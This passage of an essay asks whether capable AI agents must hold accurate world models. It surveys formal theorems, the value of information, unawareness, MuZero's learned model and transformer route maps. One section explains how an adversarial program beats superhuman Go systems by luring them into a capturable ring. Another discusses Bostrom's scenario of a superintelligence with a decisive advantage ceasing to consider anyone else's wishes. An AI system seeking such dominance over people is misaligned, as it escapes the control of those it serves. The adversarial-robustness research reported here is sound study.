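An agent whose goals are all immediate needs no world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues proved in their second theorem that even a perfect record at goals for the very next step puts no limit on any of the probabilities. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely success is. A robot that must get through one of two doors on its next move will choose the left door whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.2. Brooks was therefore right about agents that never plan beyond their next move.

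Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure on a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random actions and made them more competent by giving them longer records. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and as the agents mastered deeper goals, the error fell at the rate one would expect from the theorem. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on competence at every goal. But an environment with 20 states is far simpler than a town, and a low average can hide large errors about a few things.

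The theorem also implies that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be reliably good at long tasks that depend on it. For example, an AI with a blind spot about the weather might still be excellent at chess, but it would be bad at running a farm.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covered only agents that never choose at random and always see the true state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions.

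Random choices make an agent's knowledge harder to detect. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between left and right can know nothing about the door and still succeed at least half as often as the best possible robot. Cifuentes therefore had to assume a failure rate below 0.5. Allowing random choices also weakens the guarantee. With fifty pushes and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12 for a probability of 0.5, and from 0.015 to about 0.05 for a probability of 0.01.

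Cifuentes's result about hidden states is stranger because it applies even to an agent that can't see anything. Suppose the factory robot is blind. It can still wander at random until it bumps into the door, and since it has no deadline, it will eventually push the door fifty times. It may achieve its goal without ever finding out. Wandering is as good as any other plan, so the only decision that matters is the first turn, and the robot needs to know the door's probability to get that right.

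This result depends on the choice of goals, as Cifuentes acknowledges. The goals concern the true state of the door. If they concerned only what the robot observes, a blind robot could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the door. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

Cifuentes also showed that an observer can recover an agent's world model using far simpler goals. The original proof used goals that could be fulfilled in a huge number of ways, such as having a door open three times in ten pushes, which can happen in many different orders. Cifuentes used goals with only two alternatives, such as "the door opens on the next push" and "the door stays shut for the next *s* pushes". If the door opens with a probability of 0.3, the robot should choose the second alternative when *s* is 3, because its probability is 0.34, but not when *s* is 4, because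 its probability is then 0.24. From that switch alone, an observer can infer that the door's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32. So competence at a much smaller set of goals than Richens and colleagues required can reveal an accurate world model, though the set must still include goals about the door.

### Distinctions that no task tests

Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead assumes low average regret over a set of tasks. This is closer to how people judge real systems, but it leaves room for blind spots. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 could be perfect at 98% of its tasks and fail completely at the other 2%. If those failures all concern the same subject, the agent may know nothing about it.

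In one part of Nayebi's paper, an agent bets on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the true chance is 0.9, the right bet wins 90% of the time and the wrong bet wins 10%, so betting wrongly cuts the agent's chance of winning by about 89%. If the true chance is 0.51, the wrong bet wins 49% of the time, so betting wrongly cuts it by only about 4%. An agent with low average regret must therefore be right about most of the bets that aren't close, but it need not be right about those that are nearly even.

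An agent can bet perfectly if it knows only whether each event is more likely than not. Nayebi described pairs of environments in which the same bets are always best although the probabilities differ. To infer an event's probability from the agent's choices, an observer has to offer it a different kind of choice, such as one between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced chances, a perfect agent's choices give the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the agent's average regret is 0.01, the typical error can be as large as 0.15.

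Nayebi proved a similar result about memory. Suppose the robot is standing at the sticking door. The door has a 0.9 chance of opening on days when the robot has seen a caretaker oil the hinges, and a 0.1 chance on other days. If the robot doesn't remember whether it saw the oiling, it must bet the same way on both kinds of day, and its average regret on those bets will be at least 0.44. A robot with lower average regret must therefore remember whether it saw the caretaker oil the hinges.

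But the robot has to remember the caretaker only if its tasks include a bet on the door. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. Nayebi also proved that if two agents do well at the same tasks and remember nothing beyond what those tasks require, their memories contain the same distinctions, so they also leave out the same things. Different AIs could therefore end up with the same blind spots, which would make it harder for them to catch each other's mistakes.

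Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, identified more precisely which differences an agent can ignore. Their agent works in several environments, and nobody tells it which one it is in. Suppose a robot starts each day in one of two buildings and has to find the way out from the same fork in a corridor:

- If going left takes three minutes in one building and four in the other, and going right takes ten minutes in both, the robot should always go left. Yamin and colleagues call two environments *control-equivalent* if the same actions are best, or nearly best, in every state and for every relevant goal. The robot doesn't need to tell such buildings apart.
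- If going left is much faster in one building, but the two routes are about equally fast in the other, the buildings aren't control-equivalent. The robot can still go left every time, so it still doesn't need to tell them apart.
- If going left is clearly better in one building and going right is clearly better in the other, a robot that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them by the time it reaches the fork.

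For the factory-building AI, a town whose residents would love a factory is control-equivalent to one whose residents would hate it, as long as the residents of both towns are powerless.

Even when an agent must tell two environments apart, it doesn't have to understand them. The robot at the fork could tell the buildings apart by remembering a carpet stain that appears in only one of them. Yamin and colleagues showed that an observer could work out from an agent's memory how each environment responds to the agent's actions, but only with further assumptions. The memory must contain enough to predict the agent's success at extra goals, which the theorist designs to test what each action leads to.

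*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) applies the same idea to actions. An *affordance* is an action that will do what the agent intends in its current situation. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot whose gripper is next to the block, but not for a robot across the room. The paper proves that an agent that is good at long tasks must encode a *partial world model*, which accurately predicts the results of the agent's affordances. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can predict the results of any other action.

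A partial model can also be better than a complete one. Suppose a task has only one solution, a particular sequence of five actions. A robot that considers 20 actions at every step has 3.2 million sequences to search, while a robot that considers only four has 1,024. But if the solution needs an action outside those four, the second robot will never find it. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest that an agent occasionally try actions outside its partial model. They proved that an agent can do this and keep most of the gain in speed.

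They also tested the idea by having a language model plan for a simulated robot arm that had to push three blocks together. When the language model predicted the results of any action, the search found no successful plan in the four attempts allowed. When it first listed the feasible actions and predicted the results of only those, the search succeeded after 2.75 attempts on average, and the robot finished the task in about five steps. Each figure is an average of only four runs, and the test measured how efficiently the system searched, not what the language model knew. Still, the system performed better by ignoring part of its world.

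### When the environment changes

Richens and colleagues tested their agents on new goals in an environment that always works the same way, but real environments change. In the earlier *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Such a model represents what causes an event as well as which events tend to follow it.

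Adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one, as Richens and colleagues point out. Suppose that whenever a motor in the factory is hot, a warning light comes on at the same moment, and that the robot can't tamper with the light. To achieve its goals, the robot needs to know that the heat and the light go together, but not which causes the other. If an electrician then disconnects the light, a robot that knows that the heat causes the light can work out that the motor may still be hot, while one that has only learned that they go together may conclude that the motor is cool, touch it and burn its gripper.

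An AI that has to work in many places, or whose actions change the world a lot, would therefore need to know a good deal about causes, but only about those that matter for the changes it has to adapt to.

An agent can be perfectly competent at the either-or goals and still be unable to answer some questions about causes. Suppose the robot can push the sticking door or pull it, and each works half the time. It pushes, and the door stays shut. Pulling would also have failed if the two always work on the same occasions, but it would have opened the door if exactly one of them works each time. The robot does equally well in both cases without knowing which it is in, because it can never push and pull at the same moment. Nayebi proved that, in general, an observer can't recover the answers to such "what if" questions from an agent's choices. People often ask these questions when they assign blame,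 so an AI could be very good at getting results and have no settled view about who was responsible for them.

### Who chooses the states and the goals?

In all of these theorems, the researchers decide what counts as a state and which goals the agent must achieve. If the factory's states include the positions of its doors and machines but not the night watchman's moods, the robot can have a perfect world model that contains nothing about his moods. If the researchers added his moods to the states and required the robot to achieve goals such as "annoy the watchman at most three times in ten visits", the robot would have to predict what annoys him. In effect, the theorems show that an agent that is good at a wide range of goals about some subject must be accurate about that subject.

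An AI with a single final goal might never need to be good at annoying the watchman or at avoiding annoying him. The theorems would apply to it more directly if one sufficiently ambitious goal required as much of an agent as a long list of different goals.

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other also excludes many of the most important events. The robot can push the door fifty times because the door swings shut after each push, but it can't fall down the lift shaft twice because it can't get back to the top. The proofs rely on how often something would happen in repeated attempts, so they establish little about an agent's grasp of anything that can happen only once, including its own destruction.

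The theorems show that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its policy encodes certain probabilities, which someone who knew what the agent would do for each goal could calculate. A printed table listing the best first move for every goal would encode the same probabilities, although a table has no beliefs. Richens and colleagues accept this point. They claim that the model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

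Conversely, an agent might understand its environment very well but be very bad at planning. It would then fail at long-term goals, and its choices might not reveal what it knows.

Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will one day use such procedures to extract world models from AI systems and make those systems safer. They note that the same calculation also works for an agent that chooses well only relative to what it believes the probabilities are. The calculation then recovers the agent's believed probabilities, which may be wrong. If the robot wrongly believes that the door opens on half of all pushes, its choices will yield the figure 0.5. An engineer with no other information about the door can't tell whether that figure is a fact about the door or the robot's mistake.

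## Does an open-ended goal make everything worth knowing?

The strongest case against lasting blind spots starts from open-ended goals, such as producing as much as possible for as long as possible. Unlike an AI that only has to get one factory running, an AI with such a goal is never finished, and almost anything it could learn might help it one day.

To keep expanding for a century, the company's AI would have to find sites, buy steel, generate power, fight lawsuits and predict elections. Each of these is a goal in its own right, so an AI with a single final goal might come to resemble the many-goal agents in the theorems of Richens and colleagues. The AI also can't tell which of these goals it will be pursuing in fifty years.

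### What an ambitious agent stands to gain

Bostrom describes a special case in which an agent has an enormous amount to gain from cognitive enhancement. The agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence. It might then gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the whole future of life from Earth and the use of whatever resources it could reach in space. If one decision determines what happens to a galaxy, even a tiny improvement in the agent's judgement is worth a great deal to it.

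Goals that look easy to finish can have a similar effect. One of Bostrom's examples is an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as it has no better use for the resources.

An agent that kept testing its paperclips would become extremely sure about them. It would also have a reason to study anything that could fool its tests, such as a faulty camera, but no such reason to study opera. Cognitive enhancement includes better reasoning as well as more knowledge, and an AI that can work out almost anything in a second has less need to know it beforehand.

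A more direct argument for broad knowledge is that facts may take little storage. Suppose a fact has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 1,000 units to an agent. Keeping it is worth 0.1 units on average. This is the fact's *option value*, the value of having it available in case the agent needs it. The agent should keep the fact if the storage would be worth less than 0.1 units in any other use. A long future makes the option value larger. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 every year for a thousand years, the agent has a nearly 10% chance of needing the fact at least once, and keeping it is worth about 95 units.

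### Preparing for an unknown task

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, proved a result that seems to support this argument. His agent first gets evidence about a system and decides what to store. It then learns which task it faces, and must act on what it stored because it can't go back to the original evidence.

Suppose the company's AI reads the residents' letters in spring, then deletes them and keeps only some notes. In autumn the owners tell it which decision it has to make. If the only possible decision is between the river and the hill, the notes need only record whether the AI's credence that the residents object is above or below 0.125. If the owners might instead ask about the quarry bypass, where the threshold is 0.7, the notes must also record whether the credence is above or below 0.7. Each new threshold adds another distinction. If the possible decisions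 are so varied that any two different credences would call for different choices in at least one of them, the notes must record the exact credence.

Wentworth proved that this holds in general. The smallest set of notes that allows the best possible choice in every task contains exactly the agent's posterior, meaning its credences about the system after it has updated on all the first-round evidence. The proof has two steps:

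- If two batches of letters lead to the same posterior, the same choices are best in every later task, so separate notes would waste space.
- If they lead to different posteriors, some task calls for different choices, so an agent with the same notes for both would sometimes choose badly.

The notes therefore keep everything the letters revealed about the residents' objections and leave out the rest, such as the handwriting. They can take any form that preserves the distinctions, including a code that an engineer wouldn't recognise.

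The theorem assumes that the agent will accept no loss of performance to save space, so a task with a one-in-a-trillion chance of coming up counts as much as one that comes up every week. Suppose instead that an AI weighs space against performance, and that only one decision depends on whether its credence is 0.50 or 0.51. The decision has a threshold of 0.505 and stakes of 80 units, and the AI has a one-in-a-million chance of facing it. If the AI records 0.51 when the letters supported 0.50, its expected loss is 0.005 × 80 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.0000004 units. It should round the number off unless the space needed for the extra digit is worth even less than that.

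The theorem also covers only evidence the agent has already received about a system the theorist has chosen. An AI that never gets any letters can satisfy the theorem by keeping its initial credence.

### Learning later and letting knowledge lapse

In Wentworth's set-up, the evidence disappears after the first round. In real life it often remains available, so an agent can wait and learn a fact when it needs it. Suppose looking up the fact in the earlier example would take 50 units of effort. Storing it now has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving those 50 units, so storing it is worth only 0.005 units instead of 0.1.

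Waiting works less well when the evidence won't last or the need is sudden. The AI can measure the river next year, but it can't interview a resident who has died, and it won't have time to study floods once one has started. It might therefore record a lot of perishable evidence and leave most of it unread. This would leave it with blind spots, which it could remove quickly if it realised it needed to.

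Even a very powerful AI has finite resources, and an unbounded goal doesn't make it less careful with them. Suppose storing a fact is worth 0.1 units to the AI, but using the same storage to schedule deliveries is worth 0.2. If the AI's ambitions make everything a million times more valuable, those values become 100,000 and 200,000, so the AI still shouldn't store the fact. A defender of broad knowledge could reply that sorting useful facts from useless ones also takes effort, so it may be simpler to follow the evidence on every subject.

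As an agent grows, knowledge it can use everywhere becomes more valuable. A discovery that adds 0.001 units to a factory's output is barely worth having for a company with one factory, but it is worth 1,000 units to a company with a million. In the original example, finding out whether the people near one river have objections is worth at most 5 units, however many factories the company has elsewhere. So as the AI expands, it has more reason to improve its physics and engineering, but no more reason to understand one particular town.

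Knowledge can also stop being useful. If the AI becomes so powerful that residents can no longer close its factories, it gains nothing more by learning how they feel. This could easily happen in Bostrom's special case, where the first superintelligence has a decisive advantage. That advantage makes good judgement very valuable to it, but would also mean it no longer had to consider what anyone else wants, unless its final goal already concerned them.

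Bostrom argued that an agent can have a reason to delete even part of its own utility function, if that part takes up a lot of storage relative to the chance that it will ever matter. If an agent could sensibly discard some of its goals, it could surely discard a file about people who no longer affect its plans.

A careful AI might keep its file on a town's people anyway, in case they regained some influence. But it would have little reason to keep studying them as they changed, so after fifty years the file could be intact but badly out of date.

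### Do errors spread?

So far we have treated each fact separately, but an agent uses its beliefs to judge other beliefs. If a false belief about a useless subject can cause mistakes about a useful one, the agent has a reason to be right about both.

Suppose the AI is certain that nobody in the town is protesting, although many people are. It also relies on the local newspaper for steel prices, and its credence that the newspaper is reliable is 0.9. It assumes that a reliable newspaper's reports are right 95% of the time and an unreliable one's are right half the time. The newspaper now reports a protest. Since the AI is certain that the report is false, its credence that the newspaper is reliable falls to 0.47, and after a second such report it falls to about 0.08. The AI then ignores an accurate report about steel prices and pays too much for steel.

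An AI's errors can spread to its other beliefs even when it applies Bayes' rule correctly. How far they spread depends on what the AI uses them for. If it wrongly believed that the chess player Capablanca came from Oslo, and it never read anything else about chess, the error would probably not spread.

Ignorance doesn't spread the way errors do. An AI that gave a protest a credence of 0.5 would expect reliable and unreliable newspapers to report one equally often, so its credence that the newspaper is reliable would stay at 0.9 after the first report. An AI with a coarse model that had no place for protests could skip the report and keep trusting the steel prices. The danger that errors will spread therefore gives an agent a good reason to get rid of false certainties, but it can do that by admitting that it doesn't know, without finding out the truth.

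A coarse model is less safe if the agent takes it to be complete. An agent is *unaware* of a possibility if it has never considered it, which is different from considering it and thinking it unlikely. Galanis, in *The value of information under unawareness*, showed that information can make an unaware agent worse off, even if the agent has correct credences about everything it is aware of. He traced this to the agent misunderstanding what it can learn from changes in its own awareness.

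For example, suppose a spring flood would destroy a factory by the river. The chance of a flood is zero after a winter with little snow and 40% after a winter with heavy snow, and the two kinds of winter are equally likely. The AI has never thought of floods, so it builds by the river and gets 64 units on average.

Now suppose that insurers send out leaflets about flood cover only after winters with little snow, when they know they won't have to pay. When a leaflet makes the AI think of floods, it checks the records and finds that they come in one year out of five. It then builds on the hill for 70 units, although the river is safe that year and would have yielded 80. After heavy snow no leaflet comes, so the AI still doesn't think of floods and builds by the river, where it can expect only 48. Its average falls from 64 to 59. An AI that understood why insurers send leaflets only in some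 years would average 75.

### Irrelevant, or only apparently irrelevant?

An agent has to judge what is relevant using the world model it already has. The 1 in 10,000 chance in the argument about facts that are easy to learn is the agent's own estimate, and it may be wrong.

Suppose the AI still thinks there is a 50% chance that residents object to the riverside site, but believes there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that residents who object can close it. It therefore values a survey that would reveal whether they would close the site at 0.0035 units, and builds by the river without one. In fact, the law has changed and residents who object can always close the site. Building by the river now yields 40 units on average, while an AI with the survey's answer would get 75, so the survey is worth 35 units. The AI undervalues the survey by a factor of 10,000, the same factor by which it underestimates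 the chance that residents who object can close the site.

If the AI builds many factories, it will probably lose one early on and revise its estimate. It won't get that chance if its first mistake is irreversible.

An agent has no estimate, not even a low one, of the probability of a possibility it is unaware of, so it has nothing to revise. It also can't use the formula for the value of information to calculate the benefit of answering a question it has never asked. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, studied what happens when such an agent discovers a possibility it had left out.

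Karni and Vierø give an example from the French attempt to build the Panama Canal. Doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out of the beds. Mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors badly wanted to stop the disease, and the bowls were highly relevant to that goal. But they didn't know how the fever spread, so they had no reason to investigate the bowls.

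In the standard model, learning only removes possibilities, and Bayes' rule can't raise a credence that starts at zero. Karni and Vierø allow the list of possibilities to grow by building it from the actions and results the agent knows. Each possibility assigns a result to every action. If an AI can build a factory by the river or on the hill, and knows only that a factory may run or close, there are four possibilities. When it discovers that a factory can also flood, there are nine.

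The agent then reduces the probabilities of its old possibilities by the same proportion and gives the difference to the new ones. If it had credences of 0.6 and 0.4 in two old possibilities and gives the new ones 0.2 in total, the old credences become 0.48 and 0.32, still in a ratio of three to two. Karni and Vierø call this *reverse Bayesianism*, because ordinary learning removes possibilities and scales up the rest in proportion. Their rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibilities should get.

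It also doesn't limit how much a discovery can change the agent's choices. Chambers and Hayashi (2018), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Comment*, proved that when an agent learns of a new consequence, its preferences among the actions it already had can reverse in any way. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, imagine an injured athlete who thinks a painkiller gives him a 50% chance of competing next month. Without it, he expects to compete next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it would rule out next month and might end his career. The drug had seemed to have no drawback but is now clearly worse than doing without it, and more information about how quickly it worked wouldn't have warned him.

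In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) defined a value of awareness alongside the value of information. He proved that, apart from effects of scale, the two add up to a constant, so one falls as the other rises. An agent that sees little value in further information may therefore have little left to learn, or it may be unaware of the possibilities that would make the information valuable. The agent can't easily tell which, because in both cases it calculates that it should stop looking.

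A sufficiently intelligent agent would at least notice that it had been surprised before, but the agent in the 2013 model always takes its latest list to be complete, however many discoveries it makes. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2017) corrected this by adding a result called "none of the above", to which the agent gives both a probability and a utility. Suppose a patient can take an old medicine or a newer one that works better in tests. A patient who thinks she knows every possible outcome will take the newer one, but one who fears side effects nobody has thought of may prefer the old one.

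Discoveries can reduce or increase this sense of ignorance. Karni and Vierø note that when explorers mapped a new region, less of the Earth was left to find, whereas discovering the structure of DNA showed biologists how much they still had to learn.

An AI that expects surprises can leave itself a margin for error and put off irreversible steps. It can also use some of its resources to investigate randomly chosen subjects it has dismissed. If one in fifty turns out to matter, the AI has learned that it is a poor judge of relevance and should search more widely. Random checks are a good way to correct a credence that is too low, but they can't reach anything the AI has never thought of. The French doctors could have picked at random from every cause of yellow fever they could name and still never have investigated the bowls of water.

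## Do trained AI systems learn only what their tasks reward?

Unlike the agents in the previous sections, which weighed the benefit of learning something against the effort, most trained AI systems never decide what to learn. A training algorithm runs a neural network on many examples, scores its mistakes with a penalty called a *loss*, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to reward.

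A blind spot in a trained system can therefore have two explanations. Greater accuracy might not have improved the system's performance at its task. In that case the blind spot is rational neglect, which the theory of the value of information predicts, even if the designer or the training process left the accuracy out. Alternatively, greater accuracy would have helped but training failed to produce it, which shows that an agent can have a good reason to know something and still not know it.

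### Models that only have to be right about value

Some engineers deliberately design agents whose models leave out parts of the environment. In reinforcement learning, the *value* of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows a given policy. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an agent with limited resources should have a model that is right about value, whether or not it is right about anything else.

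Their definition uses the Bellman update, which re-estimates a state's value by looking one step ahead:

updated value = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a chosen set of policies and value functions if they produce the same Bellman update in every state for every policy and function in the set.

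Suppose the robot in the company's factory turns into a corridor. It has a 60% chance of reaching the loading bay (value 10) and a 40% chance of reaching a dead end (value 0). If there is no reward on the way and we ignore γ, the update is 6. Another model wrongly predicts that the corridor always leads to the canteen (value 6). This gives the same update, so the two models can be value equivalent even though the robot never reaches the canteen. A value-equivalent model can therefore make false predictions as well as omit detail.

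The false prediction starts to matter if the owners give the robot a second task, in which the canteen has a value of 10 and the other places have none. The accurate model now gives an update of 0 and the false one gives 10. Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until only the true model is left. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a model has 1,900 probabilities to get right. If it has to give correct updates for ten independent value functions under every policy, up to 1,000 of those probabilities can still vary freely, but with 20 such functions none can. In the theorems about capable agents, a wider range of goals likewise required a more accurate model.

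Grimm and colleagues also tested whether this selectivity is useful. They trained some models to predict the next state as well as possible and others to be value equivalent. Both kinds were trained on the same kind of data, with a limit on their complexity. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in several small tasks, such as moving between four rooms and catching a falling object. In those two tasks, their advantage was especially large when the limit was strict. The result resembles Omohundro's resource balance principle, except that the researchers chose what the model should be right about.

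*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this kind of model a "task-relevant misspecification", since it can be correct about value but wrong about what the agent will observe.

### What MuZero's model leaves out

The best-known system of this type is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain how it works:

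- One network turns the board or screen into a *hidden state*, which is a collection of numbers.
- A second network takes a hidden state and a possible move, and computes the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- A third network predicts, from any hidden state, how good the position is and which moves MuZero's search would favour.

MuZero uses these networks to explore many sequences of moves before it plays one. Its training penalises errors about reward, value and choice of move, but not about what the board or screen will look like, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the board.

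MuZero learned chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero, which had the rules, at chess and shogi, and was slightly better at Go. It also set records for average performance across 57 Atari games. A system can therefore be superhuman at a task without being trained to predict what it will see.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects a simplified version of MuZero's loss to a form of value equivalence. But training that aims at value equivalence might not achieve it. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and the Atari game Breakout. They compared each model's reward predictions with the actual rewards.

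The predictions were very accurate a step or two ahead but got worse further ahead, even when the agent followed its usual policy. He and colleagues also had the models evaluate every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four actions in the other two games. The models' errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

MuZero's search normally concentrates on moves that its policy already favours. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the learned model, the search failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. In the pole game it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. The guidance had steered the search towards moves whose outcomes the model could predict accurately.

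Some of this is rational neglect, because an agent that will never crash its spacecraft on purpose has little use for precise predictions about doing so. But in the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also made poor predictions about the better policies that the same agents adopted later. Accurate predictions could have helped the agents discover those policies sooner by planning. The agents were in the same position as the factory-building AI that undervalued a survey because it was wrong about the law.

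Later research found more errors that are hard to explain as neglect. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained versions of MuZero with an added decoder network to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state. The decoder redrew familiar Go positions accurately. For positions from early in training, which the final program rarely encountered, it drew blurry stones in the wrong places. In Atari games, the pictures got worse as MuZero looked further ahead. The programs still played well because planning corrected many of the errors.

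In the Atari games, the decoder often blurred the score, which a player can usually ignore. In Breakout, it also omitted the ball, which a player must track. The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position, since the ball covers only a few pixels and leaving it out would add little to the decoder's error.

In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) found a fault in the loss for versions of MuZero whose models predict by drawing one of several possible outcomes at random. The loss squares the difference between the value of the predicted outcome and the value of the real one.

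In the corridor example, an accurate model predicts the loading bay 60% of the time. Its prediction is wrong 48% of the time, with a squared error of 100 each time, so its average loss is 48. A model that always predicts the loading bay is wrong only 40% of the time, so its average loss is 40. Training therefore favours the overconfident model, which gives the corridor a value of 10 instead of 6, and more data won't help. Voelcker and colleagues showed how to correct the loss by subtracting the variation in the model's predictions. The original MuZero avoids this fault because its model doesn't make random predictions. The fault is purely a failure to learn, since the agent would choose better with the right value.

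### A taxi driver with a strange map

MuZero's training never rewarded a complete picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied *transformers*, the type of network used in language models, that were rewarded only for predicting the next turn in routes between points in Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The real street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

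The networks predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. This is weak evidence that they had learned a good map, as Vafa and colleagues showed with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

They therefore reconstructed the street map that the networks' routes implied. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They also forced the networks to take detours. A network that had learned from shortest routes completed 99% of trips without detours, but only 69% when random detours replaced 1% of its turns. A network that had learned from random wandering still completed about 97% of trips when random detours replaced half its turns. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks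 were very far from having recovered the true map.

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the network that had learned from random wandering and found a highly accurate map. They identified a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could use the patterns to tell, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there.

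The network also used this map. Beckmann and colleagues altered its activity so that it represented the taxi as being next to its destination, and checked whether its next turn would reach the destination from there. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. They also activated the pattern for one intersection, fed in a turn, and looked at which other pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection.

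The network's main problem was keeping track of the taxi's position. In the test that produced the strange street map, it made an illegal turn on 8.5% of rides. The signal for the taxi's position sometimes weakened, and patterns for other intersections interfered with it. Removing the interference reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63–90%, depending on the type of failure. The signal weakened sharply when the taxi had made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test.

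Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpreted one of the original tests, which checks whether a network accepts the same continuations for two routes that end at the same intersection. A network with a coherent map should, so Vafa and colleagues had treated failure as a sign of an incoherent map. But the network had placed both routes at the correct intersection in all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues checked, including the 94 that failed the test. It made its mistakes later, because the complete rides were unusually difficult.

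Training seems to have left these mistakes uncorrected because getting 0.1% of situations right hardly reduces the loss. The network also seems to store its map efficiently. It uses similar patterns for intersections that allow the same turns, so when it confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal. But mistakes that hardly affect the loss can still keep a passenger from arriving when a road is closed.

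Beckmann and colleagues' detailed findings are about the network that coped well with random detours. They don't show that the network trained on shortest routes, which coped badly, had an equally good map.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and other researchers then asked whether a transformer that predicts the motion of planets has learned Newton's laws. They tested its *inductive bias*, the patterns it tends to assume when it extrapolates from a little information. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a little information about forces to predict other forces correctly.

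The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately. But when the researchers searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions of the forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity. The network was about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data. (A token is a small piece of data, such as part of a word.)

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, compares this with the history of astronomy. Kepler found the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained why they have those shapes. A network can predict a planet's next position using something like Kepler's curves, so its training did little to reward representing forces. That seems to be why it didn't learn the force law.

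However, the law would have been useful for other tasks. The 2025 study found that models with a better inductive bias also did better after retraining for new tasks that relied on the same underlying world model. The follow-up calls the reason for the original failure unclear and relates what transformers learn to their inductive biases. If a different design could have learned the law from the same data, its absence from this network was at least partly a failure of learning. The network may also have represented more than its answers showed, since Vafa and his colleagues judged it by those answers, as in the taxi study.

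### The Go program that couldn't see a ring

In the Go studies, the system lacked knowledge that was plainly relevant to its goal. KataGo is a Go program that became superhuman largely by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program specifically to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

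The attacking program won by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs, so these systems shared a blind spot.

KataGo rarely met such positions when it played against itself, so its mistake about them did little harm. Bostrom's agent with incoherent credences is similar, because it has little to lose until a clever bookmaker seeks it out. Once opponents knew about the ring, KataGo lost games because of the mistake, which gave its developers a strong reason to correct it.

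In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against the attack: training on positions that people had constructed to show it, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

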